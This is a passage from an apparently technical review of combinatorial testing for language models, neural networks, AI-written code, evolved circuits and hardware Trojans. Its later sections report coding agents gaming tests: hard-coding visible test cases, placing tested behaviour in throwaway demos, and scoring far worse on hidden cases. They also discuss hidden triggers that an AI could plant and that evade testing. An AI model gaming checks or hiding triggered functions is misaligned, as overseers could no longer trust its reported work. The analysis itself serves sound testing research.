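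A feasible experiment could settle this. With ten distortions that are either on or off, each question has 1,024 versions. Running all of them for 1,500 questions would take about 1.5 million runs per model, fewer than Wan and Wang made in total. The results would show the smallest number of distortions that makes a model fail each question, and whether the counts decline before seven.

### Interactions among words

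Other researchers measure interactions among the words of a prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use a method developed in earlier work by Li and Zhang, among others. They hide some of the words, record the model's score for the correct answer, and repeat this for every possible selection of words. In the sentence "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean "beginner". Suppose the score for that meaning is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 2.0 with both visible. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects, 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.7. For a set *S* of any size, the formula is

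*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S′*|) × *v*(*S′*)

where the sum runs over every subset *S′* of *S*, including the empty one, and *v*(*S′*) is the score when only the words in *S′* are visible.

Most interactions are tiny, and the largest 3% to 5% were enough to reproduce the model's scores closely. This result could have turned out otherwise. The full set of interactions always adds up to the model's score, but that is true of any function, so it is not evidence about language models.

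The few important interactions could still involve many words each. One example has 13 words, which have 8,192 subsets. The method counts two kinds of interaction for each subset, one that needs all its words and one that needs any of them, for 16,384 in total. Three per cent of that is about 490. There are only 377 ways to choose one, two or three of the 13 words, so the important interactions could include many larger groups.

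Some interactions among larger groups of words also matter. In one example, a model had to choose which animal does not lay eggs, and the correct answer was dogs. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" had a strength of 0.52, nearly as much as the 0.62 for "lay" and "eggs". When the researchers changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the four-word interaction fell to −0.06, the two-word interaction barely changed, and the model switched to a wrong answer. Across 50 open models, interactions among many words were generally the most sensitive to such changes. Larger models and models with further training were less sensitive overall, mainly because their interactions among few words had become more stable.

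This is evidence against low order inside the model, but it doesn't show that a tester needs many conditions to trigger a failure. The wrong answer about the dogs needed only one change, the capital letters in a heading. A tester who had listed capitals as a parameter could have triggered it without knowing anything about the four words.

### Covering arrays for language models

Researchers have applied covering arrays to language models since at least 2023. In *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing*, Garn, Kampel and Leithner took yes-or-no questions, treated each word as a parameter and its synonyms as the values, and generated rewordings that covered every pair of synonyms for different words. They used the known answer to the original question as the oracle, assuming that synonyms preserve the meaning. They showed that the method works in practice on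 T5 and LLaMA. The same researchers have since released an open tool, KomMKonLLM. According to *Zusammenfassung* (Leithner, Kampel and Garn, 2025), it builds such tests from a single sentence at whatever strength the user chooses.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used a sequence covering array to reorder the options of multiple-choice questions. Four options have 24 possible orders, and six of these are enough to include every order of any three options. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, and counted a question as inconsistent if the model chose a different option in any of the six orders than in the original. It was inconsistent on 21% of marketing questions and 98% of algebra questions.

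For four subjects they also ran all 23 reorderings. The six orders exposed 78% to 100% of the inconsistent questions found with the full set. Random orders might have done about as well. If five of the 23 reorderings change the answer to a question, six random ones include at least one of those five 82% of the time. Inconsistency can also reflect a lack of knowledge. The model got only 21% of the algebra questions right, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that always picks the first option would fail every consistency test of this kind.

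The array also covers the wrong property if an option's position matters more than its order relative to the others. Earlier studies cited by Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that models prefer certain positions. In the array's six orders, the options that were originally first and last never appear third, and the two middle options never appear second. On many questions, the test would therefore not detect a model that overlooks correct answers in third place. A Latin square puts every option in every position with only four orders.

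The order of changes to the prompt also matters. In *Brittlebench* (2026), combining several changes usually lowered accuracy further than one change did, and making the same changes in a different order could produce substantially different results. An ordinary covering array doesn't vary that order.

The newest comparison favours search over combinatorial coverage. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested a BMW car assistant and other applications built on language models. Their parameters include the kind of place a driver asks for, the politeness of the request and the number of misspellings. One application had 11.7 million combinations. STELLAR starts with random combinations, keeps the ones that produced the worst answers, and mixes and alters them to make new tests. It found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the baselines, which included random and combinatorial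 methods. Sorokin and colleagues counted failures rather than causes, and some failures may share a cause because a search tends to return to a weakness it has found, although they removed near-identical requests.

Their tests also don't control how each request is worded. A language model turns each combination into a sentence, and it can word a polite request for an Italian bar with a rating of 4 in many ways. If one wording fails, the cause may be a word that isn't in the list of parameters. Covering a combination once therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant can handle it in other wordings.

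### Answers that vary between runs

The argument for covering arrays assumes that a combination that triggers a failure does so every time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to the same question even when its options were in the same order. Some of the inconsistency they measured may therefore not have come from reordering the options.

Wan and Wang set their models to choose the most probable next word every time, which should in principle remove variation between answers to the same input, but some remained. Many weak edits had left the input unchanged, so each model received 37,842 groups of identical inputs. Qwen2.5-VL gave differing answers within 8% of these groups, and in 1.6% one answer passed and another failed. For Qwen3-VL, the shares were 1.7% and 0.6%.

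Wan and Wang also reran every joint failure of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. Of the affected questions, 97% for Qwen2.5-VL and 95% for Qwen3-VL still failed under at least one joint change. Random variation therefore can't explain most of the failures. The oracle was imperfect, since another language model graded many of the answers. When they checked 71 failures from questions that had failed only once, they could confirm 57.

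Passing tests were much more stable. Of an equal number of passing tests rerun from the same questions, only 0.3% failed for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.6% for Qwen3-VL. But each question has 400 joint tests, so even at a rate of 0.3%, about one in 400 passes would become a failure on a second run. The rate is probably lower for questions with no known failures, but a question that passes every test once may still fail one when rerun.

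When a model's answers vary, one pass is weak evidence that a combination works, as it is for faults that depend on timing. If a combination fails in 1% of runs, the tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Repeating a 25-test array 299 times for each of 1,500 questions would take about 11 million runs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest using arrays in which every combination appears several times, and note that the number of repetitions needed has yet to be determined. The repetitions can be in different tests, with different values for the remaining parameters. This takes about as many runs as repeating the same tests and covers more of the larger combinations, but the results are harder to interpret. If a pair passes in four tests and fails in the fifth, the tester can't tell whether the model's answer varied by chance or a third condition was involved.

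## What could be covered in a learned system

Wan and Wang chose the four parameters of their pairwise arrays themselves. They could have chosen others, because a learned system has no specification that lists what may vary in its inputs. Researchers have tried to derive such a list from the model's neurons, features that a second model extracts from the data, the objects in an image, the system's operating conditions, and the training data.

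### Neurons

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a single number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. A year later, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, extended the idea to combinations. Their tool, DeepCT, treats each neuron as an on-off parameter that is on when its output is above zero. They give an example with four neurons and four test inputs:

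| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 3 always have the same state, and so do neurons 2 and 4. The other four pairs of neurons show all four combinations of on and off. Sparse coverage is the share of pairs that show every combination, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Dense coverage is the share of possible combinations, counted across all pairs, that appear, here 20 of 24, or 83%.

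In an ordinary program, the tester could cover the missing combination by adding a test with parameter 1 on and parameter 3 off. But a tester can't set neurons directly, and perhaps no input turns on neuron 1 without neuron 3. DeepCT uses a solver to look for the smallest change to an image's pixels that produces the missing combination. If neurons worked like switches, ten tests would cover every pair in a layer of 64, but DeepCT generated an average of 4,073 tests per image for one such layer.

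Ma and colleagues tried DeepCT on two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They first made 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 1,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 266 of the images, at least one network misread at least one copy. They then drew 50 of the remaining 734 images and ran DeepCT on them. For each network, it found misread copies of all 50 images.

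Excluding the images on which random changes had succeeded makes random testing look worse than it was. But DeepCT also did much better on the remaining images, and its solver is a more likely reason than its coverage of combinations. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, whereas a solver that knows the weights can choose changes that all push the neuron in the same direction. If all the weights are equally large, the solver can move the neuron about 50 times as far as a typical random change does. A fair test of coverage would compare DeepCT with a solver that searches for misread images without trying to cover combinations.

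Later evidence gives little reason to use neuron coverage as a guide to failures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that wrong behaviour still appeared after coverage reached 100%. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, by contrast, 10,000 test images of digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks. The choice of activation threshold probably explains much of the difference, so a tester can make the same tests look thorough or inadequate by changing it.

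Wan and Wang cite a later evaluation in which raising neuron coverage did not reliably help find defects. This may be because neuron coverage also counts unrealistic inputs, as Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage*. A tester can raise it with images unlike any the system will receive in use.

A newer measure, NLC, uses no thresholds. It adds up how much the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary, alone and in pairs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates other problems. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set can't be less thorough. NLC therefore ignores any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests.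 The same four tests give 62.5 if the smaller values come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Features extracted from the data

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The first compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the second rebuilds the image from that list. For handwritten digits, about nine numbers can represent an image of 784 pixels. Training pushes the distribution of each number towards a standard bell curve, so researchers can divide its range into equally likely intervals. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa treat the numbers as parameters and the intervals as their values, then count the three-way combinations that a set of images covers.

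This measure does increase with variety. In one experiment on artificial images of simple shapes, a set with shapes in two of the six possible sizes covered 61% of the combinations. Adding about 12,000 images of shapes in a third size raised coverage to 71%, while adding about 221,000 images with the original two sizes raised it only to 63%.

The evidence that the measure predicts failures is much weaker. Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. But each test set in a series was the previous set plus more images. Adding images can't lower either number, so both would rise together even if coverage were unrelated to failures.

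*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) uses the same parameters to generate tests. It builds a covering array of intervals, picks a point inside each row's intervals, and uses the second network to turn that point into an image. It can also restrict the points to distances from the centre where only about one random draw in 10,000 would fall. Images made from these points should resemble rare inputs.

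To find failures without knowing the right answers, they ran two networks trained on the same data and counted a failure whenever the two clearly disagreed. The table gives the results for three-way arrays with 20 intervals per parameter. For the first three data sets, the last column adds the two networks' error rates on real test images, which gives the highest possible rate of disagreement there:

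| Images | Parameters | Tests, typical region | Failures, typical region | Failures, rare region | Highest possible on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 14,658 | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Clothing | 12 | 17,777 | 24% | 27% | 14% |
| House numbers | 30 | 29,702 | 19% | 25% | 8% |
| Airport runways | 8 | 13,504 | 13% | 17% | – |
| Simulated driving | 23 | 26,028 | 6% | 6% | – |

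Networks disagreed more often on rare images in four of the five data sets. However, even on typical generated images, they disagreed far more often than they could have on real photographs. Some of the generated images are therefore probably unclear, and the networks may disagree about images that have no right answer. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) also objects that CIT4DNN targets rare inputs rather than a model's weaknesses, so the inputs may not expose any.

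### Objects and operating conditions

Some image classifiers name every object they recognise in a photograph, and they can learn misleading associations from their training data. If nearly every training photo of a keyboard also shows a mouse, the classifier may report a mouse in any photo of a keyboard. GIST-NJU's *LV-CIT*, a 2024 method, tests how well classifiers handle such correlations. It uses the object labels as parameters and takes its source images from two public collections, VOC and COCO.

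A classifier already has a list of labels to cover, but a plain covering array would require strange pictures. VOC has 20 labels, and eight tests can cover every combination of presence and absence for each pair of labels, but the pictures would contain an average of ten kinds of object. If no picture may contain more than four kinds, the tester needs at least 35 pictures, because each object must appear with 19 others, three at a time, which takes seven pictures per object. The labels also leave out the rest of the scene, such as the lighting, so a classifier could recognise every pair of objects by day and still miss a dog at dusk.

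For cars and trains, engineers describe the conditions in which a system should work, called its operational design domain. Suppose an engineer lists four kinds of weather, three kinds of road, three kinds of lighting, and light or heavy traffic. These make 72 combinations, but 12 scenes can cover every pair of conditions from different categories. If the system fails in snow at night, the engineer knows which conditions to investigate.

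Dola and colleagues write in CIT4DNN that hand-made lists reveal failures but take experts a lot of work to build and are hard to construct for complex images. They also mention a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. The failure needed only two conditions, the colour of the trailer and the brightness behind it. A pairwise array would have included them together if both had been on the list, but the 12 scenes above do not specify the colour of other vehicles. Knowing which conditions to list is also difficult when building input models for ordinary software.

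Wiesbrock (2026) objects in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that covering combinations ignores how often each occurs. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%. Wiesbrock argues that because developers must accept some errors, tests need to include cases in proportions similar to those in real use.

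The proposal adds probabilities to the list of conditions. Engineers specify how likely each condition is on its own and describe how the conditions depend on each other, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm works out the probability of every combination. Testers can use these probabilities to draw representative scenes and calculate how many they need for a given quality target.

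This is a sound objection to using a covering array to estimate accuracy, and it resembles Hamlet and Taylor's point about reliability. It matters less for finding weak spots. If snowy nights make up one scene in 1,000, a representative sample of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none, while a pairwise array always contains at least one. But one scene isn't enough, because a system that fails on half of all snowy nights has an even chance of passing a single test.

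Testers could run many images for each combination and weight the results by how often that combination occurs, as Wiesbrock does to correct the figures for cats and dogs. But with only 12 of the 72 combinations tested, they would have to assume that accuracy on the other 60 follows from the pairs. Either approach also depends on the engineer's list, and probabilities for weather and lighting can't make up for leaving trailer colour off it.

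### Combinations missing from the training data

Researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech, including Kuhn, Kacker, Erin Lanus and Laura Freeman, have also developed a way to apply the same counting to the data a model learns from. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues measure the share of valid *t*-way combinations that appears in a data set. Their measure uses simple features of the inputs and outputs, so a data supplier can check its data without access to the model.

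Comparing two data sets gives the set difference, which contains the combinations that appear in one and not in the other. Suppose a driving system's training data contains four kinds of scene: a clear day on a motorway, a clear day in a city, a clear night on a motorway, and a snowy day in a city. In use, the system meets clear days, clear nights and snowy nights, all in a city. These are the pairs:

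| Factors | In the training data | In use | In use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | clear day, clear night, snowy day | clear day, clear night, snowy night | snowy night |
| Weather and road | clear motorway, clear city, snowy city | clear city, snowy city | none |
| Light and road | motorway by day, city by day, motorway by night | city by day, city by night | city by night |

Two of the seven pairs in use are missing from the training data, a difference of 29%. A check of single values would have missed this gap, because snow, night and city each appear in training. The direction of the comparison matters because the four of nine training pairs that never occur in use are wasteful at worst, while the two pairs missing from training may cause failures.

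*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses the same difference to choose which examples people should label next. If the unlabelled data on used cars includes a 20-year-old car with 150,000 miles and 168 days since its last inspection, and no labelled car has that combination, the combination is in the difference.

The measure uses sets, so it ignores how often a combination occurs. A single photograph of a snowy night in a city would reduce the difference in the table to zero, although the model would learn very little from it. This is a serious weakness if rare combinations cause errors, and not only missing ones. In the CIT4DNN paper, Dola and colleagues cite a study of real faults in which networks went wrong on inputs that were underrepresented in training. Their own results fit this, since disagreements were more frequent in the rare region for four of the five data sets,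 though unclear images could account for part of that increase.

A missing combination may not cause errors, because a model that has learned about snow and about night may cope with both together. If the model does make errors on snowy nights, it is hard to tell from ordinary data whether the missing combination caused them. Snowy nights are difficult to photograph and interpret, so a model might do badly on them even after seeing thousands. A better experiment would train two models on the same number of images, with snowy nights removed from only one training set. If missing combinations matter, the model that never saw a snowy night should make more errors on snowy nights than the other model, and about as many elsewhere.

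### Coverage against equal numbers of random samples

A set of tests chosen for coverage should be compared with an equally large random set drawn from the same list. CIT4DNN compares the two on coverage and speed, but not on the number of failures. For typical images, random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests to cover every triple. The difference probably has little effect on how many failures a tester finds. With 20 equally likely intervals per parameter, 14,658 random images of digits would already cover about 84% of the triples. Random sampling and the covering array also use each interval about equally often, so a similar share of their images should cause disagreements.

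For rare images, the random sampling tested drew images from the whole space and discarded those outside the rare region. It did far worse there, and did not cover all the triples even after producing more than 500 million images in an hour for every data set. A tester could instead pick a random direction from the centre and then a distance within the rare range, so that every point would be usable. The higher failure rate in that region is a reason to test rare inputs, but it doesn't show that a covering array is needed to choose them.

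Wan and Wang's experiment, in which people chose the factors, comes closest to a fair comparison. Their pairwise arrays found more of the affected questions than random tests did, but the procedure may explain part of this lead. Wan and Wang skipped any test that repeated an earlier input. They replaced skipped tests in the arrays with the strongest remaining changes, which were especially good at finding failures, but replaced those in the random sets with other random tests. About 42% of the listed inputs were repeats, so replacements could make up a large part of each array. For two of the four models, the worst of the 64 arrays still found fewer affected questions than random tests did on average.

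There is some evidence that covering combinations of well-chosen factors helps, but hardly any that covering neurons or extracted features does. The people who choose the factors have to know what could matter, as with the trailer and the bright sky. Extracted features don't require that knowledge, but their meaning is often unclear. A developer may learn that a network fails when the second number is in its third interval and the fifth is in its seventeenth, without knowing what the images have in common. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa acknowledge that no method can yet reliably identify which features such numbers represent, or even count the features. For one collection of small colour photographs, the number of useful parameters ranged from 11 to 63, depending on the autoencoder. With 20 intervals per parameter, there are 1.3 million three-way combinations for 11 parameters and 318 million for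 63.

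## Whether the bound would hold for systems designed by AI

No published study appears to have counted how many conditions it takes to trigger faults in AI-written code. NIST has a project on combinatorial testing for AI, but the recent publications that NIST (2024) lists for it concern machine-learning models and autonomous systems. One obstacle is that researchers often can't tell which code in a repository an AI wrote. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and AI mistakes, uses bugs that models inserted on request, because poor records of authorship made it infeasible to collect natural ones at scale.

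Whether the bound would hold probably depends on how AI produced the system. Ordinary code from a language model resembles the code NIST studied. A circuit found by trial and error may have no branches, and a system built to pass particular tests may have only faults that those tests can't reach.

### Code written by language models

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, asked five language models to write short Python functions, in half the cases from deliberately flawed descriptions. Of 233,300 programs, 73,785 differed from a reference solution on at least one test. The median fault showed up in about a third of the tests. About 16% of the faults showed up in nearly all of the tests, but 41% showed up in no more than a quarter.

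These rates suggest that the triggers are simple, but don't prove it. If a third of the tests trigger a fault, it may need one condition that holds in a third of the tests, or ten conditions that each hold in 90% of them. The tests also came from a model used to find differences, so ordinary use would probably trigger the faults less often.

Hamidi and colleagues then kept only the hardest fault for each task and generated new tests. Test sets that covered every branch the full collection could reach triggered only 39% of these faults. This doesn't mean the faults are complicated, because there were only about ten tests per program. If one test in ten triggers a fault, ten tests would miss it 35% of the time.

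The oracle was a bigger problem. The test sets detected only 1% to 2% of the faults because a model had written the expected outputs after seeing the faulty program and often treated the program's mistakes as correct behaviour.

Studies that sort bugs into categories give weaker evidence. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024), which covers three models that are now very old, 21% of the faulty programs came from a misinterpretation of the task and 15% from a missed corner case. A program based on a misinterpretation fails on most inputs, whereas a missed corner case may take one condition to trigger, such as an empty list, or several. Codex made fewer of the cruder mistakes, and corner cases made up 24% of its faults. If that pattern has continued, better models will produce fewer faults, but a larger share of them will be hard to trigger.

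Incomplete fixes by AI could leave faults that take more conditions to trigger. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) inspected 212 code changes by hand and found that some incorrect ones had passed the project's tests. In some of these, the model had corrected a mistake in several places in a function but missed others. To trigger the remaining fault, a tester needs the original conditions plus any others required to reach the missed place.

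The main argument for expecting few conditions to trigger a fault in AI-written code is that language models learn from human code, so they should also write branches that depend on one or two variables. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that one group of researchers attributed the similarity between Codex's mistakes and people's to this training. But *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites work that found ten bug patterns unlike those in human code.

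Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects with versions that models wrote from each function's description. The AI versions had about half as many lines and independent paths. If short branches explain the interaction rule, faults in the AI versions should take even fewer conditions to trigger.

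But some of the missing branches may be checks the function needed. Suppose a shop should refuse a refund when the order is over a month old, the item was on sale and the customer has no receipt. If the model omits this check, the code has no branch for it, but the fault still appears only when all three conditions hold. The number of conditions then depends on the shop's rules, not on the structure of the code.

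Short AI-written functions will probably follow the interaction rule, but it is harder to predict whether large programs will after agents have edited them many times. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which has agents extend the same program repeatedly, notes that they tend to add new logic to existing functions rather than write new ones. Complexity therefore builds up in functions that were already complex, where nesting can raise the number of conditions needed to trigger a fault. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that bug fixes by agents often introduced code that was hard to follow.

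### Circuits found by search

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells of a programmable chip. The circuit had to output one voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone, without a clock. The algorithm started from 50 random configurations, scored each on the real chip, and made new ones by combining and altering the better ones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit worked perfectly.

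The circuit had many feedback loops and no modular structure. Thompson froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit used only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but freezing them still made the circuit work worse. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It had evolved at about 31°C. Its output for the 10 kHz tone became unsteady at 43°C, and its output for the 1 kHz tone became unsteady at 23.5°C. Each failure needs only two conditions, a tone and a temperature, so this circuit fits the interaction rule. But a tester who lists only the tone as a parameter will run two tests at the laboratory's temperature, and may see both pass. Raising the interaction strength adds combinations of the listed parameters, but still doesn't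 vary the temperature. If the tester also lists these three temperatures, six tests cover every pair and expose both failures.

Any competent engineer would list temperature as a test parameter, but hardly any would list the state of an unconnected cell, and with a conventional design they don't need to. Thompson explains that engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they couldn't otherwise predict what it will do. Those restrictions also justify leaving most physical details out of the tests, and that justification is lost when a search ignores the restrictions. When Thompson moved the circuit to another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, so even its position would have to be a parameter. Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, but acknowledged that nobody could expose them to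 every combination of conditions.

Automated search now produces commercial-grade radio circuits. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes an algorithm developed by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. It divides the chip into tiny squares, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result and keeps each change that helps. The manufactured chips work, but both researchers say they cannot explain why the layouts perform so well. Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton, whose group designs such circuits with deep learning, told The Engineer that "humans cannot really understand them".

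That may be changing. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave a language model the layouts as text, without any tools. It correctly traced the connections in all 22 and described each as an equivalent circuit, though it placed features about 16% too low in frequency on the layouts produced by a search. It then tried to repair seven designs that missed their specifications, changing at most 12 squares and using five simulations for each. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. Zhou and Sengupta did not test random changes with the same budget, so the repairs are weaker evidence of understanding than the circuit descriptions.

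A strange layout can be easy to test. One of Chenna's components has 10³²⁴ possible layouts, but the tester only needs to test the one the factory built. A passive metal structure like those in the Princeton experiment has a few connections, and its response at each frequency describes its behaviour almost completely. Thompson's circuit was harder to test because nobody knew which outside conditions mattered. Unlike Thompson's search, a search that scores designs in a simulator can't exploit physical effects that the simulator leaves out, but the finished chip may still be sensitive to them.

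### Deliberate triggers

The interaction rule describes accidental faults. Someone who hides a harmful function in a system can choose how many conditions activate it, and an AI system could do the same.

Hardware Trojans are malicious circuits added to a chip during design or manufacture. A Trojan usually stays inactive until a particular pattern appears on some of the chip's inputs. *Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing*, by Kitsos, Simos and colleagues (2015), proposed looking for them with covering arrays. *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, by Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, extended the experiments on a simulated encryption module with a 128-bit key. In one example, a Trojan monitored eight bits of the key and made the module decrypt instead of encrypt when they matched its pattern. The tester compared the module's output with that of a trusted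 program.

The first four rows of the table use their arrays, and the last applies the same formulas to a longer trigger:

| Bits in the trigger | Possible triggers | Tests in the array | Chance that one random test activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32,512 | 11 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 171 million | 112 | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | 347 billion | 720 | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 366 trillion | 17,544 | 1 in 256 |
| 64 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | at least 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

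An eight-bit Trojan is easy to find with or without an array. A tester needs 766 random tests for a 95% chance of activating it. In four comparisons, the array of 17,544 tests activated eight-bit Trojans 43 to 142 times, and random sets of the same size activated them 62 to 82 times. A random set of that size would also almost certainly contain all 366 trillion patterns, since about 8,600 tests are enough by the bound given earlier.

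For 64 bits, neither method is practical. At a million tests per second, random testing would take about 585,000 years on average to activate the Trojan, and running a full covering array would take at least as long.

Voyiatzis and colleagues assume that attackers will use few bits, because a longer trigger needs more logic gates and other inspections may then reveal it. SBA Research (2022) likewise recommends covering arrays for triggers up to a certain length and established hardware tests for longer ones. But the extra hardware may be small. Detecting a 64-bit pattern takes about 63 simple gates and some inverters, and chips can have billions of transistors.

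In software, the same trigger is one line of code that compares an input with a secret 64-bit number. Under NIST's counting method, this is one condition on one parameter, so the fault has an FTFI number of 1. Combinatorial tests of any strength would still miss it, because the secret number would not be among the values the tester chose. A low FTFI number therefore doesn't help testers find a fault when someone can choose a rare value to trigger it.

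An attacker can also choose a trigger condition that never occurs during testing. Voyiatzis and colleagues mention triggers that respond to a rise in temperature and Trojans that stay inactive when they detect a signal used for testing.

### Systems built to pass the tests

Optimising a program against known tests can hide faults unintentionally. In the earlier table for three switches, the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 form a complete pairwise array, which covers every pair of settings. Suppose an AI system revises a program until it passes these four tests, but the result is wrong for the other four combinations. The program then passes every pairwise test but fails on half of all combinations. Each failure depends on all three switches, because any two settings in a failing combination also appear together in a test that passes.

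Passing the array still rules out faults that need only two of the listed values. But the assumption that faults needing three conditions are rare no longer holds, because it comes from programs whose developers weren't adjusting them to fit a covering array. Revising a program until it passes an array of strength *t* removes the faults that need up to *t* conditions and can leave or create faults that need more.

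A simple probability calculation also shows how optimisation can weaken the evidence from passing tests. Suppose a program has an even chance of being correct before testing, and a faulty program would pass the tests 5% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the program is correct to 95%. If optimisation lets a faulty program pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that chance to only 53%.

Tests the builder has never seen restore much of the evidence. If the tester reverses every switch in the table, the new tests are 111, 100, 010 and 001. They also cover every pair, and the program fails all four. The tester has to keep these combinations secret and use them sparingly, because once the builder revises the program in response to the results, it has been optimised against these tests too.

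Experiments with coding agents show how large the difference can be. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built other agents, 11 attempts scored at least 90 on the cases the builder could see but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones. In one of these attempts, the builder had written the two visible cases into the code. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library they were supposed to build unused or missing.

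*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing combinations. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, such as joining or grouping tables in a database, and the hidden tests combine features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

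These gaps don't show how many conditions the failures needed. Suppose each hidden test uses three features, and each feature has an independent 10% chance of failing on a detail that the visible tests left out. Then about 27% of the hidden tests would fail even though no features interact.

A gap can also have causes other than optimisation. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) found that 50 of 229 code changes (22%) passed a set of generated tests but failed other tests, even before any model had revised the changes to pass the generated tests. Weak tests alone can therefore produce a sizeable gap. *OWE-Bench* (2026) suggests comparing an agent's gap with that of a fixed reference design on the same cases. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded the reference design's by 0.107 on the benchmark's reward scale, but about half of that excess was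 related to the hidden set's different mix of building sizes.

### A study that would measure the bound

Researchers could measure directly how many conditions trigger each fault by having people and AI agents build the same programs. They could write specifications for 100 programs, each with 16 on-off options, and obtain three versions of each: one by human programmers, one by an agent without access to the tests, and one by an agent that revised its work until it passed a pairwise array. Each version would have 65,536 settings, so testing every version exhaustively would take about 20 million runs. This would avoid the bias of failure reports, but the expected outputs would have to come from a separate reference program.

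The researchers should fix the counting rule in advance. For each fault, they would count the smallest number of option settings that guarantees a failure however the other options are set. Failures that disappear with the same repair would count as one fault, and the researchers would rerun all the settings after each repair to expose any faults that the repaired one had masked. They would also vary the input data, timing and machine on a sample of settings, and record separately any failure that depended on something outside the 16 options. Otherwise, a system like Thompson's circuit could appear to have no faults.

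These programs would be smaller than most real ones, so the study should also include faults from real projects. Such faults could be found with the method used in a 2026 paper. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs and identified which of those changes came from agents. It found no sign that agents' changes were more likely to introduce defects. Someone would still have to reproduce each failure and reset its conditions one at a time to see which were necessary to trigger it.

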